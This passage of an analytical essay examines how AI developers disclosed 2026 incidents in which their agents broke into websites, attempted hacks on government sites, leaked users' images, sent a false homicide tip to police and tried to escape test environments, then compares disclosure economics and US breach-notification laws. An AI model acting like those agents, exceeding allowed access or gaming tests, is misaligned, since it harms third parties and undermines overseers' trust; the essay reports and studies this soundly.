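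Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no number of days given |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public and are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

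These were the first numerical deadlines for public disclosure in this sequence of events, and they fill a gap that OpenAI had left in its August plan. But they don't cover the cases that created the demand for them. Hugging Face and the German wiki both involved third parties, so OpenAI would probably have put both on the track without a fixed deadline. Staff also have some control over the time allowed, because it depends on how they classify a case. The exception for third-party cases is reasonable in that a company may need weeks to find and warn everyone affected. But OpenAI could have set a deadline for telling those people without setting one for the public report.

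The reports also suggest that an incident can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, while Axios dates the earliest case to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered the October case months after it happened.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework, and that he hoped the move would inform common standards and regulation. The move was less voluntary than this suggests, since OpenAI had promised its framework the day after Reuters exposed the wiki.

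### Transluce and the government websites

Outsiders kept searching for websites that OpenAI's agents had reached. On 9 September, Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported further sites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones. The cases that OpenAI and outside researchers reported later that month included 53 ChatGPT users' images that agents had leaked online and a breach of an Australian government website.

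The most consequential of these outside findings came from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. It said the agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, according to ABC News, Transluce reported that agents apparently originating from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI's account alone would have given readers a milder impression of what its agents had done on government sites.

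Transluce also found rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had already linked to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

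Transluce's caution about Canada shows the main weakness of outside detection. Researchers can find edits, uploads and failed attacks on public sites, but they usually have to infer whose agents were responsible from circumstantial evidence. Only the developer has the logs that would confirm whose they were. The agents on the German wiki were easier to trace because about half had given themselves names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. Outsiders also can't see what happens inside a company, such as the behaviour during training that OpenAI reported in September.

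Even so, outsiders limited what OpenAI could keep private. In July, the pressure to disclose came from a victim with its own security team. By September, it came from people with no stake in the affected websites, who could find incidents that the site owners had missed or could not explain. A developer that knows about agent activity on the open web can no longer assume that others won't find it.

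### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its first review, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to suggest that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

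Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published a report on Friday 9 October. The police issued a statement the same day, and CBS News ran the story before Anthropic published its report. The police stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report also covered a model that had submitted forms to a government website, which the company did not name, instead of stopping before submission.

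| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Publication | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Not given | By 29 July | Given, but undated | 4 August | Irregular |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | Not given; AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August | AISI |
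| German wiki | From May | Some weeks before September at OpenAI; late August by outsiders | Not given | 4 September | Independent researchers; OpenAI already knew |
| Claude, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing for METR |
| OpenAI's six cases | Earliest in October 2025 | Not given | Not given | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September | 28 September | By 10 October | Transluce |
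| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company knew there was anything to report. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months and the police tip for about ten weeks, but Anthropic disclosed both within weeks of detecting them. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the longer part of the wait. Under OpenAI's 12-day deadline, counted from discovery, Anthropic would have reported the police tip on time if it found the tip on or after 23 September, but the public would still have waited 83 days from the event.

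The tip also shows that what a company finds depends on what it searches for. In July Anthropic looked only at cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet when it should not have. That search could not have caught the police form, which was part of an ordinary browsing task on live web pages. The September scan was far wider, but Anthropic summarised it by saying it had found nothing similar in severity to the four break-ins, or worse. That could be true even if the scan had found the tip, because sending a spam message to a police website is much less severe than stealing credentials.

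### How much did the companies leave out?

The published incidents are a small selection. On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

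The number includes failed attempts and tests in which companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. It therefore doesn't mean there were tens of thousands of hidden Hugging Face cases. Totals this large also reflect how many tests companies run. In Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, all in experiments that offered no other way to finish the task. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts.

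OpenAI published six cases in September without saying how many it had considered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the six are typical, unusually serious or comparatively harmless. Anthropic did better in its September report by stating how many transcripts it had scanned and flagged, though readers still had to accept its judgement of what counted as similar severity. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", which suggests that some of the omitted cases were unexamined rather than suppressed.

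In October, METR compared public and private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was the only case in which an outsider could check whether a company's choice of examples was skewed, and the published material was too favorable. One review of one company can't establish that this is usual, but a company choosing its own examples has an obvious reason to pick favorable ones.

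### Imitation or a common cause?

After Anthropic's July report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not make an industry pattern. By October there were many more, but most came from the same two companies. The timing, format and stated reasons of the disclosures suggest that earlier ones influenced later ones at some steps but not at others.

The evidence that OpenAI's post influenced Anthropic is strongest for Anthropic's decision to search for incidents like the Hugging Face case. Anthropic began searching two days after the post and gave it as the reason. The incidents it found were up to three months old and had attracted no attention. Anthropic might eventually have found them without OpenAI's disclosure, but there is no sign that it would have done so that week. The disclosure influenced detection as well as reporting, which goes beyond the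 sort of copying that DiMaggio and Powell describe.

The first disclosure also narrowed the search. Anthropic treated unexpected internet access as the sign of trouble in both its July review and its September scan. This made sense after the Hugging Face incident, but other kinds of misbehaviour, such as the police tip, came to light later. If other developers copy this search, their reports will be similar partly because they all looked for the same thing.

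The format of the reports is weaker evidence. Anthropic could not have copied its July account from OpenAI's technical report, which OpenAI published almost four weeks later. Anthropic placed that account in a "blameless postmortem culture", the software engineering habit that Willison had recognised in OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy. The two companies' reporting was more alike on 31 August, when Anthropic began treating security and alignment as separate failures, five days after OpenAI had done the same. OpenAI's example may have helped, but Anthropic was already running its own investigation, and the evidence in the transcripts was enough to force the change.

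METR's role in both companies' investigations is also weak evidence of imitation. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR on 29 July, and Anthropic announced its own talks with METR the next day, so it is unlikely to have started them in response. METR had been urging AI companies to open their worst incidents to investigation, which explains the similarity at least as well. Anthropic's later terms are better evidence that the first review served as a precedent. METR had publicly described the limits of its work at OpenAI, and Anthropic then offered more time, a wider range of transcripts and freer access to staff.

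Imitation is hardest to distinguish from shared pressure in the promises about deadlines. OpenAI promised a framework on 5 September. Four days later Anthropic said it was establishing a regular process with clear criteria for what it would report and when, and a week after that OpenAI published its framework. The order fits imitation, but neither company cited the other, and both had seen Reuters expose the German wiki. They also faced many of the same critics and officials, including the Federal Trade Commission, whose demands for documents Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The companies could easily have made similar promises independently under that much shared pressure.

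The precedent's effect on Google, Meta and xAI is harder to determine. OpenAI's mention of "other labs" in Irregular's environment leaves open whether a third developer was affected. If a developer said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched. Anthropic had encouraged other labs to perform similar reviews but had not asked them to publish the results.

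## When does it pay a company to disclose a failure?

A developer's silence about incidents is hard to interpret. Economists have studied similar silences since around 1980, usually in cases where a seller knows more than the buyer. Whether a company benefits from staying silent depends on how people interpret it: the company is better off disclosing a failure if they assume the worst, but can often keep it to itself if they assume there is nothing to report.

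### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or give a vague answer, but he can't lie. If he writes "at least six" on a box, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven apples he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

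The same reasoning applies to companies with failures to report. Suppose each company would be worth between 0 and 100 if the public knew everything the company knows, with all values equally likely. Assume also that the public is sure every company has the facts.

1. If every company stays silent, the public values each one at the average, which is 50.
2. Companies worth more than 50 gain by disclosing, so they disclose.
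3. The companies that are still silent are now worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 disclose too.
4. The average falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the worst-placed company has no reason to speak.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If companies behaved like this, a duty to report failures would add nothing to a law against lying.

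The result depends on several conditions that rarely hold together. Statements must be true, cost nothing to make and be free for anyone to check afterwards. The audience must know that the company has the information and draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom noted that his own version was extreme because, in effect, the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know."

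### Why companies can stay silent

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose disclosing costs 10 in the example above. If companies worth less than some threshold t stay silent, the public values a silent company at t/2. A company worth exactly t gets t − 10 if it discloses, which equals t/2 when t is 20. Companies worth less than 20 therefore stay silent, even though everyone knows they have information to disclose. For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure might include lawsuits, leaked security details and the time engineers spend reconstructing the event. A legal safe harbour would lower this cost.

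Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) later dropped the assumption that the public knows whether a company has any news. Some companies are silent because they have nothing to report, and the public can't tell them apart from companies withholding bad news. A company can therefore withhold bad news without the public assuming the worst.

To see how much they can hide, suppose that a company is informed with probability p and that values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Informed companies stay silent if their value is below a threshold t, which is easier to write as 100x. Two groups are then silent. The uninformed companies make up a share 1 − p of all companies and are worth 50 on average. The informed companies that are hiding bad news make up a share px and are worth 50x on average. The public values a silent company at the weighted average of the two groups. A company exactly at the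 threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average has to equal 100x. Rearranging gives

px²/2 + (1 − p)x = (1 − p)/2.

| Chance that a company is informed (p) | Threshold below which it stays silent (t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | about 24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | about 9 | 90% |

As the public grows more confident that companies know about their own failures, fewer companies benefit from hiding them, and the public becomes more suspicious of those that stay silent. If p reached 1, the threshold would fall to zero and every company would disclose, as in Grossman's example.

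### The chance of being found out

A company deciding whether to admit a serious incident will usually worry that outsiders will discover it anyway, which Dye assumed never happens. A simpler rule captures this decision. Let D be the company's loss from disclosing the failure. If it hides the failure and someone else exposes it, it loses D plus a penalty P for the concealment. If q is the chance of discovery, the average loss from staying silent is q(D + P). Disclosure therefore leads to a smaller loss when q is greater than D/(D + P). With D = 10 and P = 30, a company should disclose if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%.

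A rival's disclosure can make it worthwhile for a company to disclose too. Suppose the company puts the chance of discovery at 10%, so silence costs 4 on average, while disclosure costs 10. Then a rival admits to a similar failure. Reporters start asking every company in the industry about it, possible victims check their logs, and a supplier that works for both companies may warn its other customers. If the chance of discovery rises to 40%, silence costs 16 on average, and the company does better to disclose a failure it would otherwise have kept private.

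The rival's disclosure can also lower D, because the second company to disclose may attract less attention, and raise P, because hiding a failure looks worse when others are disclosing theirs. Either halving D or doubling P would lower the chance of discovery above which disclosure pays from 25% to about 14%.

However, if a more serious failure raises D to 30 and P stays the same, disclosure pays only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to hide their worst failures, unless the penalty for hiding grows with the size of the failure or outsiders can find serious failures much more easily.

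### Why bad news arrives in clusters

Companies in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings at around the same time, but good news does not cluster this way. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) explains the difference with a model.

In their model, as in Dye's, investors are unsure whether a manager has learned anything, so companies with bad enough news stay silent. But the manager also knows that public news about the whole market may arrive later. Companies have a reason to wait for it, because disclosure is irreversible and a silent company can still benefit if the public news is good. There may even be a "blackout" before the public news, in which no company volunteers anything. If the public news is bad enough, companies no longer benefit from waiting and may disclose immediately.

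The earlier example roughly shows why. With p at 0.5, a company worth 30 stays silent because it is below the threshold of 41. Suppose bad news about the industry then convinces the public that no company is worth more than 60. The threshold falls in proportion, to about 25, and the company now discloses because it is worth more than the public assumes a silent company is worth. Good news about the industry would have raised the threshold and given companies more reason to stay silent.

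A run of disclosures after a scandal is therefore weak evidence that a norm is forming. In this model, each company responds separately to the same public news, without imitating the others or feeling any obligation, and would presumably disclose less often once the news improved.

### What companies did with bad earnings

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, examined 93 randomly chosen companies listed on NASDAQ between 1981 and 1990. On average, they made one voluntary earnings disclosure for every ten quarterly announcements. Companies with good news tended to forecast annual earnings per share as a figure or a range, while companies with bad news tended to describe the current quarter in words.

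Skinner attributed the warnings to legal liability. Shareholders are more likely to sue if bad results surprise them and the share price drops suddenly, so a company has a reason to disclose bad news early that it doesn't have for good news.

Companies sometimes disclose bad news early when they could keep quiet. Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied only companies that were about to announce a large earnings surprise. Half of them kept silent beforehand, and fewer than one in ten published a numerical forecast. Companies with disappointing results were more likely to disclose something than companies with good ones, and larger disappointments more often led to firmer, more quantitative warnings.

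It is less clear whether the warnings benefited the companies. *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010) discusses earlier evidence that companies that warned had larger total falls in share price than companies that didn't. A 2007 study by Tucker attributed this to self-selection, meaning that the companies that chose to warn already differed from those that stayed silent. A manager who looked only at the raw price falls could still conclude that warning investors makes the fall larger.

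### What companies did with cyberattacks

A bad quarter becomes public on a fixed date whatever the company does, but a cyberattack may never become public at all. This makes attacks a closer comparison for AI incidents. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They put each one into one of three groups:

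- In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time.
- In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it, and an outsider then discovered it.
- The other 86 were attacks that the companies treated as immaterial.

When a company disclosed an attack itself, its share price fell by 0.33% on average over three days and by 0.72% over the month. When outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld, the price fell by 1.47% and 3.56% over the same periods.

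The larger price falls could mean that companies hide their worst attacks, or that investors punish them for hiding. Amir and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the withheld attacks were also more serious by two other measures: the companies' own estimates of the damage, and an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. They accept that investors may also be punishing companies for hiding attacks. Outsiders probably find large attacks more easily than small ones, so the 47 exposed attacks may have been worse than the ones nobody has found.

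Amir and colleagues used the same figures to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses an attack. Following an example of Dye's, they assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit. The average disclosed loss is then half of that maximum, so they doubled 0.72% and divided the result by 3.56% to get 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has occurred, and otherwise stay silent.

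The withheld attacks were more serious than the disclosed ones, so 3.56% is not what a company that disclosed would have lost by hiding the same attack. Putting the two price falls straight into the D/(D + P) rule would therefore give an unreliable figure for the required chance of discovery, about 20%.

Lawsuits seem to have opposite effects in the two settings. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same three researchers, suggests that fear of being sued is probably the real reason companies keep attacks quiet, because lawsuits almost automatically follow a disclosure. Skinner thought this fear made companies speak. Both can be right, depending on whether the news will come out anyway. If it will, a company can only choose whether people sue it over the event alone or also over the surprise. If it may not, staying silent might avoid the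 lawsuit altogether.

Companies that withheld news of attacks also had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance, and they were less likely to be in high-tech industries, which Amir and colleagues treated as a sign of high litigation risk. By that measure, companies more likely to be sued tended to disclose more, even though the researchers cite lawsuits as a general reason for staying silent. The analyst finding is easier to interpret, because closer scrutiny makes it more likely that somebody will find the attack.

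### Do companies respond to each other's disclosures?

In *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*, Seo (2020) found that companies disclose more when others in their industry do. The effect was stronger for companies that depended more on outside financing. Seo interprets this to mean that once competitors are open with investors, staying quiet does more harm to a company that needs those investors' money.

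Such studies have to separate companies' influence on each other from events that affect a whole industry at once, and two of them used arbitrary cut-offs to do so. *Peer Effects and Disclosure Timing*, by Phong Truong, uses a threshold in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) reporting deadlines that makes some companies announce their earnings earlier for reasons unrelated to their competitors' news. Their competitors then announced earlier too, apparently to avoid losing investors' attention. Doing so increased the competitors' accounting costs, and Penn State, Truong's university, points out that some of the companies under pressure were small ones that the deadline rules are meant to protect.

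*Institutional ownership, peer pressure and voluntary disclosures* (2017) compares companies just above and just below the boundary between two stock indexes, the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000. The companies are almost the same size, but large investors such as index funds own much more of the shares in those just below the boundary. The study concludes that peer pressure is an important influence on what companies disclose voluntarily.

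These results make it plausible that one AI developer's disclosure affects another's. However, they concern routine financial information, and every company in Truong's study had to announce its earnings eventually. A company that publishes its results a few days sooner because a competitor did might still not admit to a break-in nobody has noticed.

### How well do AI developers fit?

Anthropic's first review in July 2026 made it harder for other developers to claim ignorance. The review found three incidents in only about a day, so outsiders can reasonably assume that any developer with similar records could do the same. In Dye's terms, p has risen, and silence should hurt a company more than before.

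But p is fixed in these models, while a developer can choose how hard to search. A developer that never looks through its logs can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. If the public and the courts punish companies for incidents they knew about but not for those they failed to look for, each new disclosure gives developers more reason not to look. Publishing the scope of every search, including searches that found nothing, would help counter this incentive.

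Checking is the condition that AI developers meet least well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects a safer model or one that learned to game the test in training. This makes it hard for an honest developer to distinguish itself from one that only sounds honest, which is one reason to accept the considerable burden of giving METR access.

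Grossman's paper contains another remedy. Where buyers can't check a car's quality but can see whether it breaks down, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A developer could similarly promise to penalize itself, for example by pausing a line of research, if outsiders found an incident it had known about but not reported.

Readers also have limited attention. In Milgrom's analysis of this case, a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few facts reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he heard. If OpenAI chose the six cases it published in September this way, the unpublished cases would be at least as bad as the worst of the six. OpenAI may instead have picked its most serious cases, and then the unpublished ones would be no worse than the mildest of the six.

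The D/(D + P) rule easily explains OpenAI's admission of 21 July, because discovery was close to certain by then. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is harder to explain. The company reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before Reuters reported it, so it would count as a withheld incident under the definition Amir and colleagues used. OpenAI may have underestimated how many people would look for its agents after July, or it may have thought a second admission would hurt it more than the rule assumes.

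Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is a less obvious fit, because the victims the company had reached had not noticed the break-ins. However, Anthropic had already told them and Irregular before it published. Once several outsiders know about an incident, a company can no longer count on keeping it private. Notifying the victims was therefore probably the decision that mattered economically, and the public post added relatively little to its consequences. If so, a norm of telling affected parties promptly would also lead to more public disclosures, even without a requirement to publish.

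Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's model fits the timing of the summer's disclosures better than the reasons for them. In the model, companies already have bad news and release it when public news turns bad. Anthropic says it had no such news until OpenAI's admission prompted it to search. OpenAI already had bad news about the wiki but did not disclose it through several weeks of bad publicity about its agents.

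### When disclosure is worth something in itself

In the models above, admitting a failure hurts a company, except insofar as it keeps the company from looking worse than it is. But an AI developer may also gain trust from regulators, employees and business customers by reporting its own mistakes. Amir and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail in which companies gained market value by voluntarily disclosing information about their security, though that covers much more than admitting to a breach.

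Disclosure can also benefit a developer by showing how capable its models are. A report that hundreds of agents worked together to break into another company is alarming, but it also shows customers that the models are very good at hacking. If the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harms to the developer, D is negative and the developer gains by disclosing, even if there is no chance that the failure would otherwise be discovered.

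These two motives should produce different reports. A company that wants to look capable would publish dramatic attacks and leave out dull failures by its own staff. OpenAI's record is partly consistent with this, since it admitted the Hugging Face attack weeks before it revealed its staff's missed warnings. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and not about the warnings, which could also explain the order. Anthropic's admission that it had dropped some useful training exercises doesn't advertise Claude's abilities. A wish to seem candid explains it better, as does a sincere wish to help other developers avoid the same mistake.

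Even when an AI failure is already public, companies often don't describe the risk to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 9,001 AI incidents, of which 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC, and compares them with those companies' filings. In 42% of the incidents compared, no company involved had disclosed the relevant kind of risk, before or after the event, even with harms sorted into only seven broad domains. The figure falls to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as a match. The filings describe types of risk, so a missing mention doesn't prove that a company hid anything, and many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors. But the figures suggest that publicity alone doesn't make companies discuss such failures in their formal reports.

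The developers that disclosed most in 2026 were also under unusually close scrutiny. A smaller developer with fewer people watching is less likely to have a failure discovered, may gain less from a reputation for candour, and could find a single lawsuit much harder to survive. It could therefore do better by staying silent, even if it admires the two companies' reports.

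## How did data-breach notices spread from one state to fifty?

A company may report a failure it would do better to keep quiet if the law requires it to. In 2002, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. No other state followed for more than two years. In February 2005, a company called ChoicePoint sent Californians a notice that made national news, and 22 more states passed similar laws before the end of the year. By 2018, all fifty states had one.

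The ChoicePoint case is probably the best support for the idea that one early disclosure can set the rules for later ones. But ChoicePoint sent its notice because California law required it, so the disclosure itself resulted from a reporting rule.

### A break-in at California's payroll computers

On 5 April 2002, intruders got into the Teale Data Center in Sacramento, which held payroll records for the state government. According to InformationWeek, the records included the names, salaries and Social Security numbers of more than 260,000 employees, who reportedly did not learn of the break-in for about two months. State legislators, who could change the law, were among those affected, according to a note for employers by Ober and Wiseman (2003).

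The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) on 25 September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It applied to any business or state agency that held Californians' personal information on a computer, wherever the business was. If an unauthorised person had acquired that information, or probably had, the business or agency had to tell the people concerned, whether or not anyone had suffered harm. It did not have to tell a regulator. The law set no fixed deadline but required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and it allowed the police to request a postponement.

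The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, had opposed the bill as vague and overbroad. In a letter, it predicted that the duty to notify would cost Californians millions of dollars a year and would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft (Investment Company Institute, 2002).

California's law owed a lot to chance. In the manuscript of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti quote Joe Simitian, one of the law's sponsors. He traced it to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents, along with the personal experiences of the state's 120 legislators. Simitian was new to the legislature and had wanted a bill that was very likely to pass. Nothing in his account suggests he was trying to write a model for the country, and Greenberg recalls in *Right to know*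 that the law went largely unnoticed outside California.

### ChoicePoint's notice

ChoicePoint, a Georgia company, collected records on nearly every adult in the United States and sold them to employers, government agencies and others. Criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts with the company and bought people's personal data. In February 2005 ChoicePoint sent notices to about 35,000 Californians, as California law required, but at first told none of the victims in other states.

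Within days, ChoicePoint agreed to notify everyone affected. Accounts differ on how many state attorneys general demanded this. *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model*, a Pew Charitable Trusts news report from that spring, gives 19, while Greenberg and Bingisser (2008), in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, both give 38. The lower number may describe an early group, so 38 is the better figure for the total. The attorneys general had no notification laws of their own to enforce, and Bingisser thinks ChoicePoint gave in to protect its public image. Joerling (2010), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, cites a newspaper headline of 17 February in which ChoicePoint was already promising to notify 110,000 people outside California. That was one day after the date Bingisser gives for the announcement, so some of the attorneys general's letters may have arrived after the decision.

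Accounts also differ on the number of victims, with early ones giving about 145,000 and later ones about 163,000. According to Bingisser, the first figure was low because ChoicePoint had counted only people whose data the criminals obtained after California's law took effect in July 2003. So the company used the start date of a California law to decide who counted as a victim in other states. At least 750 of the victims suffered identity theft, according to Joerling.

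Other companies soon came forward. On 25 February, Bank of America reported losing a backup tape with 1.2 million records, and the payroll company PayMaxx, the shoe retailer DSW and the data company LexisNexis had disclosed breaches by 10 March. Bad news from AI developers also clustered in 2026, but the 2005 disclosures clustered partly because of a legal duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* notes that people credited California's law with forcing ChoicePoint and LexisNexis to disclose their breaches.

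### From one state to fifty

Arkansas passed the first law outside California in March 2005. The table counts states by the year in which they passed their first law.

| Year | States passing a first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 1 |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 1 |
| 2005 | 22 | 23 |
| 2006 | 11 | 34 |
| 2007 | 4 | 38 |
| 2008 | 6 | 44 |
| 2009 | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | 1 | 46 |
| 2014 | 1 | 47 |
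| 2017 | 1 | 48 |
| 2018 | 2 | 50 |

These counts start from Hamilton's (2025) state-by-state list, which has only 19 states for 2005. The list dates Florida by a 2014 statute, although Florida already had a law in force in 2005, and it puts Illinois and Ohio in 2006, although their bills date from 2005. Moving those three to 2005 gives 22, which is also Greenberg's figure. The laws usually took effect after they passed, so counting by effective date puts the peak in 2006, with 19 states compared with eight in 2005.

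In ten months, data-breach notice laws spread from one American state to nearly half of them. That passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third without a slow build-up in which advocates won over one state at a time. The later years fit their account better. Romanosky and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Walker, who argued in 1969 that legislators are wary of new laws but lose much of that caution once they can point to other states that have passed them. When enough states have a programme, he wrote, it becomes something every state ought to have, and even weak demands for it are hard to resist. Even so, the last five states took nine years to follow the forty-fifth.

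Local need doesn't explain the order in which states acted. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws earlier or faster. Party politics doesn't explain it either, since Hamilton found that half the states had divided party control when they passed their laws.

### What the other states copied

Legislative staff sometimes recorded the copying themselves. The Washington State House of Representatives' analysis of *SSB 6043* (2005) describes the state's bill as "apparently modeled" on California's statute. The bill applied to anyone who "owns or licenses" personal data, a phrase that neither the bill nor the matching section of California law defined. California let a company replace individual letters with emails, a website notice and a media announcement if letters would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people. Washington's legislators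 probably would not have chosen the same two figures independently, because the state had less than a fifth of California's population.

According to the same staff analysis, Washington's bill departed from California's law by excusing companies from giving notice of a "technical" breach that did not seem reasonably likely to expose customers to crime. Arkansas excused them if an investigation found no reasonable likelihood of harm. Such exceptions became common. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, list them in 30 of the 51 laws (50 states and the District of Columbia).

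| Feature | California's 2002 law | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unauthorised person acquires the data | Most began with this, but a majority added an exception for breaches unlikely to do harm |
| Personal information | A name together with a Social Security, driver's licence or financial account number | Nearly all used this list; North Dakota added birth dates, and Arkansas medical information |
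| Encrypted data | No notice needed | Most copied the exemption; New York and Pennsylvania withdrew it if the thief also had the key |
| Deadline | No number of days | 17 states had a number by 2018, most often 45 days |
| Recipient | The people affected | Some states added officials or credit-reporting agencies |

Some states based the scope of their first laws on recent events. Georgia's covered only data brokers, so it applied to ChoicePoint but not to a shop that lost its own customers' records. Indiana's covered only state agencies.

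Hamilton finds that only five of the 17 states with a fixed deadline in days had it in their original law, while the other 12 added it by amendment. California's official guidance recommended notice within ten business days, but the statute did not require it. Hamilton also reports that states that legislated later passed stricter first laws. The number of demanding provisions in those laws, out of three (a fixed deadline, medical data and biometric data), rose by about 23% for each year a state waited. Only ten states had any of these provisions, and one of them is Florida, which Hamilton counts as a newcomer in 2014. It is still plausible that later first laws were stricter, because a state that legislated in 2018 could learn from many others' experience.

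The notices also gradually became public records. Vaaler and Greenwood count 14 states that began publishing information about breaches between 2005 and 2019. One of them was California, which started in 2012. Its original law had involved only the company and the people affected.

### Why the notice alone would probably not have been enough

California's text was available from September 2002, but no other state copied it for more than two years, so a model statute was not enough. Large breaches weren't enough either. Joerling's list of the largest includes one at America Online, dated June 2004, that affected 30 million people, roughly 200 times as many as ChoicePoint's, and no state passed a notification law that year.

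ChoicePoint's notice was different because it showed people outside California that they had less protection. ChoicePoint had at first told only Californians that criminals had bought their data, although more than 3,000 of the victims lived in Washington State. Legislators elsewhere could easily explain the problem, and the remedy was obvious. Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Pew Charitable Trusts that other states were "a bit jealous".

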